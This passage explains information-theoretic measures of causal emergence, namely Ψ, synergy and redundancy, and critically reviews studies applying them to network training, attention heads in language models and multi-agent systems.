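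A full decomposition is impractical for more than a few parts, so they also propose a simpler test:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − the sum, over all parts, of I(part now; V next)

If Ψ is above 0, V is emergent under any definition of redundancy. If Ψ is 0 or below, the test is inconclusive, because Ψ subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it.

We can see the problem in the pairs network if we take V to be B2 and hold the first pair at "matches", so that the answer repeats B2. B2 carries 1 bit about the answer, and h3 and h4 carry 0.31 bits each, so Ψ = 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the network had a spare copy of each neuron, four neurons would carry 0.31 bits each, and Ψ would be about −0.25. No single neuron would carry more information than before, and B2 would still depend on the neurons jointly, but the test would no longer detect that.

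*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the information that Ψ subtracts too many times. The first correction adds back the information that all the parts share. With the common definition of redundancy, it raises the result for our four neurons from −0.25 to 0.69, which equals the synergy between h3 and h4. The drawback is that the corrected measure, unlike Ψ, depends on a definition of redundancy.

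A positive Ψ has little bearing on Kim's argument. Rosas and colleagues define V so that it adds nothing to a prediction made from the system's complete present state. Their emergent features predict better than each part taken separately, but Kim's rival cause is the whole pattern (h3,h4), and B2 carries no more information about the answer than that pattern does.

Ψ also measures prediction unless the data come from interventions. Mediano and colleagues explain that the same formulas can describe prediction or causation, depending on how researchers obtain the probabilities. With observed data, V may predict its own future because something else causes both. And even if a feature influences its own future, the network could still never use it for its output.

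### Ψ during training

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tracked Ψ while a network learned to predict systems that change over time, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor. They turned each system's three variables into ten by a random rotation and added noise, and the network had to predict the ten values at the next time step. They trained it on three systems, then tested it on new rotations of those three and on three other systems.

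The network had 500 neurons with fixed random connections to one another. These neurons fed a narrow trainable layer, called a bottleneck, and a final layer turned the bottleneck's activations into a prediction. A version without the bottleneck learned the training data but failed on the new rotations and new systems. The network performed best when the bottleneck had ten neurons, the same as the number of input values.

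To calculate Ψ, Rajpal and Goodman took V to be a three-number summary of the bottleneck and the parts to be the 500 fixed neurons. The prediction error fell steadily during training, whereas Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose to its highest value, ending higher when the task was harder. Networks whose summaries predicted their own future well made smaller errors. Among networks with equally predictable summaries, errors were larger when individual neurons predicted more of the summary's future. The best networks therefore had a predictable summary, and the information that predicted it was distributed across many neurons, with little in each.

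The way Rajpal and Goodman calculated Ψ limits what we can conclude about emergence. They assumed that the activations follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so they captured only linear relationships. They also divided Ψ by the size of its value at the start of training. A rise on that scale means that Ψ has increased, but it could still be below 0, and with 500 overlapping parts it could easily be negative throughout. Ψ also mixes synergy with redundancy, so it can rise merely because the neurons duplicate one another less, although they treat a higher value as a higher degree of emergence.

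The network's wiring also raises the question of whether this emergence is causal. The bottleneck feeds only the final layer, and the network computes the bottleneck's activations afresh from the 500 neurons at each step, so overwriting them at one step would not change them at the next. Part of the summary's ability to predict itself must come from the input, which is itself a predictable series. To test whether the summary affects its own future, researchers would have to set it by changing the 500 neurons, as we set B2 through h3 and h4. Rajpal and Goodman did not do this. They did remove the bottleneck, which showed that the network needs that layer to generalize, but not that the layer is useful because of its high Ψ. They say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalization.

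They found a similar fall and rise in recordings from the brains of eight rats learning a maze. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning), causal emergence in the agent's internal activations predicts its final reward. The measure divides the activations into halves, averages each half, and adds up two kinds of synergy under a Gaussian assumption, so it too depends on a choice of parts.

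### Synergy between attention heads

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues applied information decomposition to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families questions about grammar, arithmetic, common sense and other subjects, and recorded the strength of every head's output at each of the 100 tokens the model wrote in reply. They did the same for the "experts" in a DeepSeek model, which are groups of neurons that the model switches on as needed.

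They then calculated the synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads over time, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. The synergistic heads were mainly in the middle layers, and the redundant ones in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the synergistic heads matter more than others. In the first, switching heads off one after another changed the models' predictions more when the most synergistic heads went first than when the order was random. In the second, adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Noise in the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. The paper shows these losses in graphs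 but doesn't state their size in the text.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a small mathematics model further but updated only half of its heads. They ran each version five times.

| Comparison after reinforcement learning | Advantage of training the synergistic half |
|---|---|
| Against a random half | about 1.4 |
| Against the redundant half | about 5.0 |

The numbers are values of Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread between runs. A value of 5.0 means the difference was very consistent, but it doesn't measure how many more problems the model solved. When the model learned from worked solutions instead of rewards, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

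These interventions give better evidence of causal importance than the correlations with Ψ, but they intervene on heads, not on synergy. Because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, random heads differ from them in position as well as in synergy. A fairer test would compare heads with high and low synergy in the same layer. The measurement also records only the length of each head's output vector, so it can't distinguish two outputs of equal length that carry different information.

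The experiments also don't identify a high-level variable. By Rosas and colleagues' theorem, synergy between heads shows that the model could have an emergent feature but not what the feature is, so there is no particular variable to test with an interchange intervention.

### Information decomposition as a test for claims of emergence

AI researchers also use "emergence" for many other things, including abilities that appear as models grow and teams of AI agents that outperform their individual members. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that these uses need a common standard. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

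Three tests for causal emergence have been recommended. The simplest measures synergy between pairs of parts, as the study of attention heads did, and doesn't require researchers to specify an emergent feature. The most rigorous test checks whether a specified feature has unique information about the future, but it needs far more data. The third test uses Ψ.

One example comes from an earlier experiment by Riedl. Ten agents, all copies of one language model, each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Both Ψ and the pairwise synergy were above 0. Synergy and redundancy together predicted which groups succeeded, though neither did alone. This suggests that the agents had to share a goal and play different roles to succeed.

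Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to define redundancy. They ask researchers to justify these choices and to check whether the results hold under different ones. They also note that showing synergy has a causal role takes further evidence beyond detecting it.

The proposal would make claims easier to compare, but synergy alone is a weak criterion because even a single AND gate meets it. If the gate's two inputs are independent and equally likely to be on or off, they carry 0.5 bits of synergy about the output under the common definition of redundancy. Few people would call an AND gate emergent. The example doesn't refute Riedl and Rosas, who offer synergy as a necessary condition, but it means that some synergy is unsurprising in a network with millions of interacting units.

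They see information decomposition as a complement to causal abstraction, which identifies high-level variables but doesn't classify the information they carry. In the pairs network, interchange interventions show that the later layers use B1 and B2, and the decomposition shows that the two are synergistic. The decomposition alone can't show that the network uses them, because two disconnected neurons that stored B1 and B2 would carry the same 1 bit of synergy about C.
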